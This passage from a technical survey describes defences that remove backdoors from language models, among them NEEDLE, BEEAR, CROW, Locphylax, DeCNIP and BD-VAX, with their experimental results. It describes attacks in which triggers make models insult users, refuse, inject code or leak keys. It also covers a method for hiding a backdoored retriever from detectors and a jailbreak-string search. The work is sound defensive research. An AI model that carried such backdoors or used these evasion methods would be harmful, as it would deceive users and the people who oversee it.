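Each column of a layer's output matrix is a vector w that the layer can add to the residual stream. NEEDLE replaces it with

w′ = w − (b · w / |u|²) u

Since u is at right angles to every refusal direction, the edit does not change how much w contributes to refusal. And since b · u = |u|², the edited vector has no component along b:

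b · w′ = b · w − (b · w / |u|²) · |u|² = 0

A two-dimensional example shows why the protection matters. Suppose there is one refusal direction, r = (1, 0), and the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), so the two overlap. Let w = (2, 1), which has a refusal component of 2 and a backdoor component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Simply removing the backdoor component gives

w − (b · w) b = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

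The backdoor component is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead uses u = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), for which |u|² = 0.64:

w′ = (2, 1) − (2 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5)

The backdoor component is again zero, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2. The edit is slightly larger, moving w by 2.5 instead of 2. In general, protecting refusal makes the edit larger by a factor of 1/|u|, which grows quickly as b gets closer to the refusal subspace. If b lay entirely in that subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

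Editing one layer also changes what the later layers receive. A later layer may contribute less to refusal even though its weights keep the same refusal components. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After editing each layer, it runs the model again and measures how far the vectors have drifted along the refusal directions. It then uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict the drift from the activity of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The result is a correction that it adds to the MLP's output weights. The correction must not bring the backdoor back, so it only adds vectors with no component along b. In the example, these are multiples of (1, −0.75), because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. If the refusal component had dropped by 0.4, the correction would add (0.4, −0.3).

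Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on backdoored Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the same models used to test clean fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after the edit.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Gemma before | Gemma after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadNets | 100.0 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| Insult | Sleeper | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
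| Refusal | BadNets | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 11.5 |
| Refusal | Sleeper | 100.0 | 6.5 | 99.0 | 15.5 |
| Code injection | BadNets | 98.5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Code injection | Sleeper | 98.5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | | 99.50 | 1.67 | 99.08 | 5.00 |

The models' ordinary behaviour changed little. Average benchmark scores fell by less than 1% for both models. On prompts without a trigger, the KL divergence was 0.03 per token for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with more than 0.5 for clean fine-tuning.

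Targeted refusal was the hardest case because the behaviour the attacker implants is itself a refusal. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace averaged 0.86 for this attack, where 1 would mean the direction lay entirely within the subspace. With that much overlap, the protected edit is about twice as large as the plain one. Comparing triggered and ordinary replies would also mostly measure the difference between refusing and not refusing. For this attack, NEEDLE therefore uses the model's normal reply on both sides of the comparison and changes only whether the trigger comes before it.

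Even an insult backdoor overlaps with refusal. On Gemma, the backdoor's cosine similarity was only 0.11 with the first refusal direction but 0.40 with the whole refusal subspace. When Kim and colleagues removed the BadNets insult backdoor from Gemma without protecting refusal, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and protecting all four reduced it to 6.7. Adding the layer-by-layer correction for drift reduced it to 5.8, a difference of six or seven answers out of 749. Most of the benefit came from protecting several directions, and the correction, the most complicated part of the method, added little. These figures come from one attack on one model, though.

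NEEDLE's effect on safety also varied more than the averages suggest. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 4 percentage points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 in Qwen. The fall in Qwen was due to one insult backdoor, for which the rate dropped from 57% to 28.5%. Without that backdoor, Qwen's average rate would have risen by about 1 point.

There is some evidence that the edit removes the backdoor itself and not just a broad style of reply. Kim and colleagues estimated which tokens each backdoor direction makes more likely. The insult directions favored "stupid" and "idiot", and the code-injection directions favored "KEY" and "SECRET", along with pieces of the trigger such as "MAGIC". Random directions favored unrelated words. The backdoor's effect also seems to be present throughout the reply, since removing a direction estimated from only the last token of the prompt left the success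 rate of Gemma's insult backdoor at 100%.

Editing all of Gemma's layers, rather than the usual ones, reduced the ASR for the BadNets insult backdoor to zero, but it raised the benchmark loss from 0.2% to 4% and the KL divergence from 0.05 to 0.22. With the usual layers, NEEDLE also worked on insult backdoors inserted by training all the weights, leaving an ASR of 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen, and on one 12-billion-parameter model.

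All of these results assume a known trigger, but a defender may have found only a different string that produces the same output. NEEDLE estimates its direction from the replies, so such a string might lead to a similar edit. However, the decoded directions also contain pieces of the trigger, and Kim and colleagues did not test substitute strings. They also did not test attacks designed to evade this kind of edit, or whether later fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor.

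### Stand-in triggers

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for a stand-in instead, using ordinary gradient descent from start to finish.

SANDE is named after the two steps it uses in this situation, simulate and eliminate. It first trains prompt vectors that make the model give the attacker's response, then runs OSFT with those vectors in place of the real trigger. The first step needs at least part of the attacker's response, so the defender must already have seen the backdoor's output or recovered it with a method such as BAIT.

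Yi Zeng and colleagues require less specific knowledge in *BEEAR* (2024). They observed that different triggers tend to shift a model's internal vectors in a similar way, so a defender might find the shift without finding the trigger. BEEAR alternates between two optimisation problems. The inner problem keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for one perturbation δ, added to the vectors at a chosen layer, that makes the model misbehave on many different prompts. The outer problem keeps δ fixed and trains the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. In simplified form:

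inner: choose δ to minimise average loss( f(x; θ, δ), unwanted reply )

outer: choose θ to minimise average loss( f(x; θ, δ), safe reply ) + average loss( f(x; θ), ordinary reply )

The last term preserves the model's ordinary answers. After each change to the weights, the old perturbation works less well, so the method searches for a new one. Repeating the search and the weight change makes the model resist a series of stand-in triggers instead of only one.

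Zeng and colleagues reported that BEEAR cut the ASR from above 95% to below 1% for backdoors introduced through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from 47% to zero for one that made a model write insecure code. These results, on models from 2023 and 2024, showed that a defender could remove a backdoor without recovering its trigger. But the defender has to describe both the unwanted and the safe behaviour. This is easy for jailbreaking, where the unwanted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. A defender who doesn't suspect that a model leaks keys would have no reason to include a leaked key among the unwanted replies, and training against other behaviours might not affect the leak.

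CROW, which Nay Myat Min and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, avoids this requirement. It assumes that a normal prompt changes the residual stream gradually from layer to layer, while a trigger causes abrupt changes. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the vectors after successive layers, the penalty is

inconsistency = average over layers of [ 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁) ]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If a layer changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.2), it adds about 0.02 to the sum, whereas a jump to (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.4. CROW first makes a small change to the vectors of the input tokens, in the direction that increases the inconsistency most. It then trains the model to give good answers to ordinary prompts while keeping the inconsistency low under this change:

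total loss = ordinary loss + α · inconsistency

The changed input vectors serve as the stand-in trigger, but the defender doesn't have to specify the behavior the attacker wants. Min and colleagues used a small set of clean examples and reported large reductions in attack success rate (ASR) for insults, refusals and code injection in Llama 2, CodeLlama and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

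However, a layer that recognises a name or carries out a step of arithmetic may also need to change the vector abruptly, and the penalty discourages that too. The strength of the penalty, α, is therefore important. It is set to 5.5 for insults and refusals. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Gemma, CROW weakened most of the backdoors but reduced the model's benchmark performance by about 15%.

### Locphylax: overwriting the attacker's backdoor

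Defenders who plant a backdoor themselves know its trigger for certain. They hope that it relies on some of the same mechanisms as the attacker's backdoor, so that removing the planted one also removes the attacker's. Li and Kim use planted backdoors to choose which neurons to prune. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train the model against planted backdoors, using a method they call Locphylax. Unlike Iwahana and colleagues' method, Locphylax doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's goal.

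The defender begins by training the suspect model to respond to two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", with the same harmless reply, "What can I say". Clean examples in the same training set preserve its normal behaviour. An extra term in the loss, the clustering loss, pulls the final-layer vectors for each trigger towards their own average and towards the average for the other trigger:

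total loss = loss on clean and planted examples + α · clustering loss

The weight α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude. For instance, if the losses start at 2.3 and 450, α is 0.01.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger often started to produce the planted reply as well, although the trigger was not in the new training data. In one example, the trigger "Current year 2024" made a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews put "Aha" before its answer. After the planting stage, the same trigger made the model reply "What can I say ?" instead.

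In the second stage, overwrite fine-tuning, the defender trains the model on the two planted triggers paired with normal answers, mixed with clean examples. If the attacker's trigger now works through the planted behaviour, removing that behaviour should disable the trigger too. In the film-review example, the model went back to answering "Negative" with no text before it.

Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used three triggers: the letters "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The mean ASR was initially between 95% and 99%, depending on the model, and Locphylax reduced it to 5.9% for Mistral, 2.9% for Llama and 4.4% for Qwen. Clean fine-tuning left the mean ASR at 41% for Mistral and about 90% for the other two. Locphylax barely changed accuracy on the film reviews or the average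 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also left ASR at about 8% or lower for backdoors created by reinforcement learning or direct edits to the weights.

The main test was fairly easy, because the model had to give only a short classification and the backdoor added a single word. A harder test used a trigger based on sentence structure to make Llama comply with harmful requests, and Locphylax left the ASR at 23%. Lin and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero, but there were just 26 test cases, and clean fine-tuning alone had brought it down to 8% in Qwen.

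The evidence for how Locphylax works is mixed. Lin and colleagues made a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the final-layer vectors and found that the attacker's trigger and the planted ones formed a cluster. But the final layer is where the model prepares its next token, so triggers that lead to the same reply should look similar there even if the model processes them differently in earlier layers. t-SNE can also distort the distances between groups. Disabling individual attention heads gives stronger evidence. In Qwen, the attacker's trigger depended most on heads in layer 18 before the planting stage and on heads in layer 4 afterwards, as the planted triggers did. This suggests that planting a backdoor changed how the model processed the attacker's trigger. The contribution of the clustering loss is less clear, since Lin and colleagues say that overwriting is incomplete without it but give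 no figures.

### When removing one backdoor removes another

Locphylax pulls different backdoors together. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether removal would spread from one backdoor to others without that step. They put eight backdoors into the same model, removed one at a time, and measured the effect on the other seven.

They used six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. These were base models, which continue a text instead of answering as an assistant. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", in the middle of an ordinary web page. The backdoors fell into four pairs:

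- Two switched the language of the text, to French or German.
- Two changed its mood, making it positive or negative.
- Two changed its case, to capitals or lower-case letters.
- Two made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on more web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples and left the text that followed it unchanged. This is overwrite fine-tuning applied to plain text. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

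The control run left the backdoors intact in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so forgetting alone can't explain any weakening in the other runs. Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the case backdoors. The effect mostly worked in both directions, and removing the French backdoor weakened the case backdoors too. But removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

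The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove. "BOB" and "ALICE" still worked nearly every time after the other kinds of backdoor had been removed. Removing one of them did not reliably remove the other, though it did have some effect on other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues conjecture that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as writing in French. It is also possible that the association with the trigger is stronger, and has less in common with other behaviours, because every poisoned example for a fixed sentence teaches exactly the same words.

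This matters for the standard tests, which use fixed strings for the insult, the refusal and the leaked key. If this kind of transfer usually fails with fixed strings, a planted backdoor may be least useful against the attacks that researchers study most. Lin and colleagues did remove a fixed prefix, "Aha", but their method first replaced it with another fixed reply. Bouger and colleagues did not overwrite the reply first, which may explain why their results differed.

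The similarity of the triggers is a weakness of the study, because the model may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. The transfer would then be weak evidence about other kinds of trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for "BOB" and "ALICE" had the same form and kept working. Bouger and colleagues also replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They note that they might have seen more transfer with a different pair, such as French and one of the case backdoors.

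Most of these backdoors were planted at the same time, whereas an attacker's backdoor would normally be in the model before the defender planted any. The Gaperon models provide a more realistic test because their makers planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor also weakened the French and German ones, so removing one backdoor can weaken another from an earlier stage of training. Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant backdoors and then remove them, but they did not test this against an attacker's unknown backdoor.

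### Measuring whether two removals are alike

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model internally. They fed the model texts ending with a particular trigger, such as the French one, and recorded the output of every attention head and MLP layer at the last token. They then measured the distance between each component's output before and after a removal. These distances, one per component, form a profile of how much the removal changed the model's processing of that trigger.

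The profile for removing the French backdoor itself serves as the reference. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) compares it with the profile for another removal, such as the German one, by adding up the differences:

CASD = Σ | shift from the other removal − shift from the reference removal |, summed over all components

Suppose a model has three components and the reference removal shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. A removal that shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a CASD of 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. A removal that shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0 has a CASD of 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8, so it is less similar to the reference.

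Backdoors usually kept working until the CASD fell below a certain level, then the ASR dropped sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. The removals that failed to affect "BOB" never got close to its reference profile.

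The correlation supports the idea that removals spread when they make similar changes, but it partly follows from how the measure works. If a removal stops the French trigger from working, the model must process that trigger differently, so its profile will probably become more like the reference. CASD also records only how far each component's output moves, so two removals could move an output in different directions and still have similar profiles. A defender can't use the measure on an unknown backdoor, because computing the reference requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

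Bouger and colleagues also found that transfer became stronger with a higher learning rate or a larger share of triggered examples. A defender can therefore raise either one to increase the chance of removing an unknown backdoor, though more aggressive training may do more damage. In their main runs, the removal stage had little effect on most benchmark scores. The earlier training that inserted the backdoors did more harm, cutting the smaller Qwen model's MMLU score from 60.3 to 54.0. The researchers attribute this drop to training on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who planted backdoors in the same way would still have to accept it.

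### When the original backdoor survives

In *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), Xu, Hua and Xiao adapted the defensive planting idea to help an attacker make a compromised model look cleaner to detectors before releasing it. They studied dense retrievers, which convert questions and documents into vectors and return the documents closest to each question. They planted a second trigger association in a backdoored retriever and removed it with a limited amount of training, and the original backdoor survived.

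The type of model may be part of the reason. A retriever produces a vector, not text, so a planted trigger cannot overwrite the attacker's trigger through a shared reply such as "What can I say". The two triggers can also be linked to different documents. In a language model, by contrast, every trigger has to affect the same next-token predictions, which may make different backdoors more likely to share parts of the network.

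But the amount of training is at least as plausible an explanation for the result as the difference in model type. The "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors were in language models, and they also survived the removal of others. Xu and colleagues kept both stages short because they wanted the original backdoor to survive, while Lin and colleagues were trying to remove it. Bouger and colleagues found that transfer grows with the learning rate and the share of triggered examples, which fits this explanation. Running the retriever experiment with gradually more training, and a language-model experiment with gradually less, would help separate the two explanations.

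A defender can't judge success by checking that the planted trigger no longer works. A somewhat better check would be to plant several backdoors, train against only some of them, and see whether the rest disappear. If any survive, the removal has not spread far enough, but even if they all disappear, the attacker's backdoor could still be there, just as "BOB" remained in models where removing one backdoor had suppressed several others.

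## Pruning the neurons and weights that carry the backdoor

Pruning aims to disable the weights that turn a backdoor's trigger into the unwanted behaviour, since the backdoor can't work without them. Such weights must exist whether the trigger is a rare word, a prose style or an input length, so in principle the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal.

Pruning could also take little work. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or about 352,000 in total. An attacker who wants the model to pass as normal has to preserve most of what those neurons do. If the backdoor depends on a few thousand of them, the defender can disable those and repair any damage with a short round of fine-tuning, but identifying them is difficult.

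### Pruning what clean inputs leave idle

The first methods came from research on image classifiers. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, relies on the observation that some neurons in a backdoored classifier respond almost only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the classifier and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer. The defender then prunes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images starts to fall, and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

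The fine-tuning is needed because an attacker can prepare for the pruning. Kang Liu and colleagues built such an attack themselves, in which the attacker removes the idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the others, and then puts the idle neurons back as decoys. Pruning by activity then removes only the decoys. But the backdoor shares its neurons with ordinary behaviour, so fine-tuning on clean images changes those neurons too and tends to weaken the backdoor.

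In 2021, Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang proposed adversarial neuron pruning, which tests how fragile the neurons are instead of how active. They found that slightly changing the neurons of a backdoored classifier, in the most harmful way possible, often makes it give clean images the attacker's label. Their method multiplies the weights of each neuron by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these multipliers, m, on clean images:

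choose m to minimise a · loss(m) + (1 − a) · [ largest loss(m + δ) over small changes δ ]

The first term keeps the classifier accurate, and the second makes it robust to the worst small change to the multipliers. The constant a sets the balance between them. Turning down the neurons that carry the backdoor effectively reduces the second term, so the defender prunes the neurons whose multipliers end up near zero. This works best when the attacker's label is the easiest mistake to provoke. A chat model can go wrong on clean text in many ways, so the worst change to its neurons may be unrelated to the backdoor. Li and Kim cite adversarial neuron pruning for one of their baselines, but that baseline just removes the smallest weights, so it doesn't show whether the method works on chat models.

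Inactivity is also weaker evidence that a neuron can be removed from a language model than from an image classifier. A few hundred photographs can cover every sign a traffic-sign classifier has to recognise, so a neuron that never responds to them is probably not needed. A chat model knows far too much for a few hundred prompts to cover. If one request in a thousand involves a certain skill, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. Neurons that help with Estonian grammar or an old programming language could then look as idle as neurons that respond only to "BadMagic". A backdoor can also rely on active neurons, since a model that insults the user still needs the neurons that produce fluent English.

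*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* includes a comparison with Wanda, a general pruning method that removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. On backdoored copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Wanda reduced the mean ASR from 81% to 37%. The MT-Bench conversation score dropped only from 7.9 to 7.0, but the share of HumanEval programming problems the model solved fell from 49% to 2%. A defender who tested only the model's conversation would have missed this loss of coding ability. Code may be more fragile than conversation because one wrong character can break a program.

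Li and Kim tried a version of Fine-Pruning on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. When they could change all the weights, they used Wanda's measure to choose the idle neurons, pruned them, and fine-tuned the model on 200 clean examples. The mean ASR for targeted refusal fell from 82% to 46%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 83%. When they could change only the adapter, they chose what to prune at random. The ASR was then 65%, worse than the 52% from fine-tuning the adapter without pruning.

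### Pruning attention heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, pruned attention heads instead of neurons, without using the trigger or a clean model. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, a small text classifier from 2018, which they used to label film reviews as positive or negative. They compared six ways of choosing the heads:

- **Gradient:** prune the heads whose weights have the least effect on the loss for clean data, judged by the size of the gradient.
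- **Gradient with sparsification:** do the same, but add penalties during fine-tuning that push weights towards zero.
- **Layer-wise variance:** prune the heads with the lowest variance, taking 20% of them in the early layers and up to 80% in the deepest.
- **Random ensemble:** remove heads at random to make several different pruned models.
- **Reinforcement learning:** have a program pick heads one after another, usually the one with the lowest variance but sometimes a random one.
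- **Bayesian:** run the model repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off, and prune the heads with the lowest uncertainty.

Except for the random ensemble, these methods extend the idea behind Fine-Pruning to attention by removing the heads that seem to matter least on clean data. Chapagain and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on about 60,000 clean reviews, far more data than most defences for chat models use.

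Two of the tested attacks, HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, have no fixed trigger word. HiddenKiller rewrites a review with an unusual sentence structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or poetry. The label flip rate is the share of rewritten negative reviews that the model classified as positive. For HiddenKiller, plain fine-tuning left a flip rate of 41.7%, and the best method, gradient pruning, left 31.7%. For StyleBkd, plain fine-tuning left 35.4%, and the best method, reinforcement learning, left 28.1%.

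Both attacks therefore still worked after all six methods. Pruning also added very little to the effect of a larger learning rate. Fine-tuning without pruning, at two and a half times the usual learning rate, left flip rates of 33.4% for HiddenKiller and 28.2% for StyleBkd, which differ from the best pruning results by less than the variation between runs. Some of the remaining flips may not come from the backdoor, because a biblical paraphrase of a bad review could confuse a clean classifier too. Chapagain and colleagues give no flip rate for a clean model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

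### DeCNIP: finding neurons with a substitute trigger

If activity on clean inputs is a poor guide, the defender can look for neurons that behave differently when the backdoor is active, but this requires an input that activates it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* introduces DeCNIP, a July 2026 method that first searches for a string to substitute for the trigger and then uses it to find the neurons.

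DeCNIP deals only with jailbreaking backdoors. The researchers compared the internal vectors of backdoored models on benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the early layers, the vectors for harmful requests were similar with and without the trigger. By the middle layers, the trigger had moved them towards the vectors for benign requests. DeCNIP therefore searches for a string that makes the model treat a harmful request as if it were benign.

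It begins with the three tokens "!!!" in front of 50 harmful requests. The loss measures how far the model's output for these requests is from its output for benign ones:

loss = sum of cross-entropy( output for string + harmful request, output for benign request )

At each of the three positions, the program uses the gradient to find replacement tokens that should lower the loss, and keeps the ones that do. It then makes a batch of new strings, each with one randomly chosen replacement, and continues with the best string in the batch. After each round, it tests whether the current string makes the model comply with enough of the harmful requests. If so, it adds the string to a set of detected triggers.

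DeCNIP next compares each neuron's average activation with these strings to its normal level without them, which is the mean of its averages for benign and harmful requests. It selects a neuron if both averages are positive and the strings raise its activation by more than an absolute threshold η and by more than a proportion λ of the normal level. In two of the three weight matrices in each MLP layer, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign and moves by more than η.

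For Llama 2, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that goes from 3 to 4.2 rises by 1.2, or 40%, so DeCNIP selects it. One that goes from 6 to 7.2 also rises by 1.2, but that is only 20%, so DeCNIP leaves it unchanged. A neuron that goes from −0.4 to 0.9 changes sign and moves by 1.3, so DeCNIP selects it under the second rule. The method selects about 0.1% of neurons on average and multiplies their weights by 0.1, which weakens the neurons without removing them.

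The researchers tested DeCNIP on models with four different backdoors, two of them made by editing the weights directly. The table shows the mean attack success rate, in per cent, on 712 harmful requests the search had not used. The last column is for the attacker's original trigger, not the strings the search found.

| Model | No defence | Wanda pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
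| Llama 2, 7B | 82.36 | 20.93 | 54.06 | 10.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81.08 | 37.02 | 52.67 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 30.01 | 25.56 | 2.05 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 67.92 | 32.50 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 3.06 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 65.18 | 29.86 | 22.61 | 2.52 |

The mean fell by 96%, consistent with the claimed relative reduction of more than 95%. The reduction was only about 87% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in a sixth model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. As claimed, the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance on average over three benchmarks, although MT-Bench scores fell by more than 5%.

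However, the selected neurons don't seem to be dedicated to the backdoor. Setting their weights to zero in one Llama 3.1 model, instead of multiplying them by 0.1, reduced the share of programming problems it solved from 47.9% to 0.5%. Even multiplying by 0.01 reduced it to 4.5%. The usual case for pruning is that the removed neurons do little except respond to the trigger. DeCNIP relies on the weaker claim that a moderate reduction disables the backdoor before it severely damages the model's other abilities. The multiplier therefore matters, but the paper reports it inconsistently. Its list of settings gives 0.01, while its tests of different values show that the default was 0.1.

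### Would the search find the same strings in a clean model?

The strings that DeCNIP finds look nothing like the real triggers. In a Llama 3.1 model with the trigger "BadMagic", one was "DEV grpcCONS". The strings worked about as well as the real triggers on average, and sometimes better. In one Gemma model, the real trigger drew harmful replies to 37% of requests, and one of the strings drew them to 57%.

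Such strings may set off the backdoor, or they may be ordinary jailbreaks. The search adapts GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding strings that jailbreak chat models with no backdoor. GCG usually uses much longer strings. Three tokens leave far less room to manipulate a model, so it would be surprising if a three-token string jailbroke a well-protected clean model most of the time. But some clean models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are easy to jailbreak.

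The researchers did not check this by running the search on clean copies of the same models. They also accepted a string only if its success rate was above 90% of the original trigger's. The paper assumes a defender who doesn't know the trigger, and that defender can't calculate this threshold. With a threshold chosen some other way, the search might accept weaker strings or miss good ones.

The best evidence that the strings are connected to the backdoor is that turning down the neurons they activate also disables the original trigger. But that could also happen if all jailbreaks suppress refusal through some of the same neurons, because turning those down would make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably, with or without a trigger. Safety fine-tuning shows that stronger refusal can be enough to do well on this test. It cut the ASR to about 3% or less in three of the five models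 without searching for a trigger. Safety fine-tuning did much worse on the two Llama models, where DeCNIP may be acting on something more specific. Measuring compliance with harmful requests without a trigger before and after the edit would help separate the two explanations.

A user worried about jailbreaking may not care which explanation is right, but it matters more for other backdoors. A model that leaks a key in response to a harmless coding request doesn't have to treat a harmful request as benign, so there is no reason to expect DeCNIP's search to find the trigger or the neurons behind it.

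### BD-VAX: finding neurons with planted backdoors

Li and Kim presented BD-VAX, their method based on planted backdoors, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It resets the neurons that the planted backdoors change most, because Li and Kim assume that different backdoors use many of the same neurons. They named it by analogy with vaccines, which expose the immune system to harmless versions of a virus. In Llama models, the method resets only MLP neurons, because Li and Kim's experiments suggested that backdoors are stored in the MLP layers.

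The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect model. For each pair, they take 500 ordinary examples and create a poisoned copy of each by adding a new trigger and a new unwanted behaviour. They fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the ordinary and poisoned examples together, and another on the ordinary examples alone. Subtracting the weights of the second from those of the first gives the change due to the planted backdoor:

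Δᵢ = weights of poisoned variant i − weights of clean variant i

Both variants start from the suspect model, so any backdoor already in it should largely cancel out in the subtraction. The general effects of fine-tuning should largely cancel out too. However, the poisoned variant trains on twice as many examples, so some of the difference may come from the extra training unless the defender equalises the number of training steps.

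Li and Kim then give each neuron, or channel, a score that combines the size of its changes with how well they agree across the variants:

score = average size of Δᵢ + 0.01 · average over all pairs of max( 0, cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) )

The formula counts negative cosines as zero, so disagreement doesn't lower the score.

Take a neuron with only two weights and three planted backdoors, which change them by (0.03, 0.04), (0.04, 0.03) and (0.03, −0.04). Each change has a size of 0.05. The cosine is 0.96 for the first and second changes, −0.28 for the first and third, and 0 for the second and third. With the negative value set to zero, the average is 0.96/3 = 0.32, and the score is

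0.05 + 0.01 × 0.32 = 0.0532

A second neuron whose changes have an average size of 0.052 but never agree scores 0.052. It would rank above the first neuron on size alone, but the agreement term raises the first neuron's score above 0.052. That term adds at most 0.01, so it matters mainly for neurons whose changes are similar in size.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the defender resets the top 3% of MLP channels, about 10,600 neurons, to random values like those they had before training. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples to repair the damage. If the defender can change only the adapter, they zero the adapter's changes to the top 35% of channels instead.

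Li and Kim tested this on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with the five standard attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for targeted refusal when the defender can change all the weights.

| Attack | Before | Magnitude pruning | Fine-Pruning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.94 | 84.68 | 59.09 | 7.54 |
| VPI | 73.99 | 39.52 | 27.62 | 5.56 |
| Sleeper | 63.31 | 55.58 | 36.84 | 8.43 |
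| MTBA | 95.83 | 86.88 | 56.33 | 5.32 |
| CTBA | 77.98 | 62.37 | 48.32 | 6.50 |
| Mean | 82.01 | 65.81 | 45.64 | 6.67 |

BD-VAX cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) for sentiment steering from 28.16% to 2.10%. Three of the five sentiment attacks initially worked on less than 14% of prompts, so the other two, BadNets and CTBA, are more informative. The ASR fell from 59.3% to 2.5% for BadNets and from 60% to 6.5% for CTBA. BD-VAX also cut the ASR for code injection in a 7-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA model from 67.4% to 2.0%. Li and Kim report results for 13-billion-parameter models too, where more backdoor behaviour remained in some cases.

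The attack caused most of the damage to ordinary performance, and the repair step probably accounts for most of the recovery. On a model attacked with the sentiment version of BadNets, BD-VAX brought the MT-Bench score back up to 5.68, slightly lower than fine-tuning alone did. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 13.6% to 17.6%, compared with 23.0% for the original model.

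### How much BD-VAX depends on the planted backdoors

BD-VAX worked better with more planted backdoors. When only the adapter was available, the BadNets refusal attack still succeeded 40.9% of the time with one pair of variants and 10.7% with six. Pairs beyond the fifth added little, and sentiment steering needed fewer pairs. Six pairs require twelve rounds of fine-tuning before the repair begins, and the defender has to repeat them for every suspect model.

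The agreement between variants, which is central to the vaccine analogy, mattered less for disabling the backdoor than the size of the changes. Li and Kim tested the two parts of the score separately on the BadNets refusal attack. Scoring by size alone left an ASR of 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% for the full score, while scoring by agreement alone left 77.0%. Adding agreement to size raised average benchmark accuracy slightly, from 58.9% to 59.4%, so agreement may help spare a few useful neurons.

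The defender also has to choose the share of neurons to reset without knowing the trigger. For the BadNets sentiment attack, resetting 1% of channels cut the ASR from 59.3% to 6.0%, and resetting 3% cut it to 2.5%. Resetting 6% cut it to 2.0%, but average benchmark accuracy then fell below the attacked model's. Li and Kim note that the best share varies with the model and the task. They could measure the ASR for each setting, whereas a defender facing an unknown backdoor would have to choose the share by testing it on planted backdoors.

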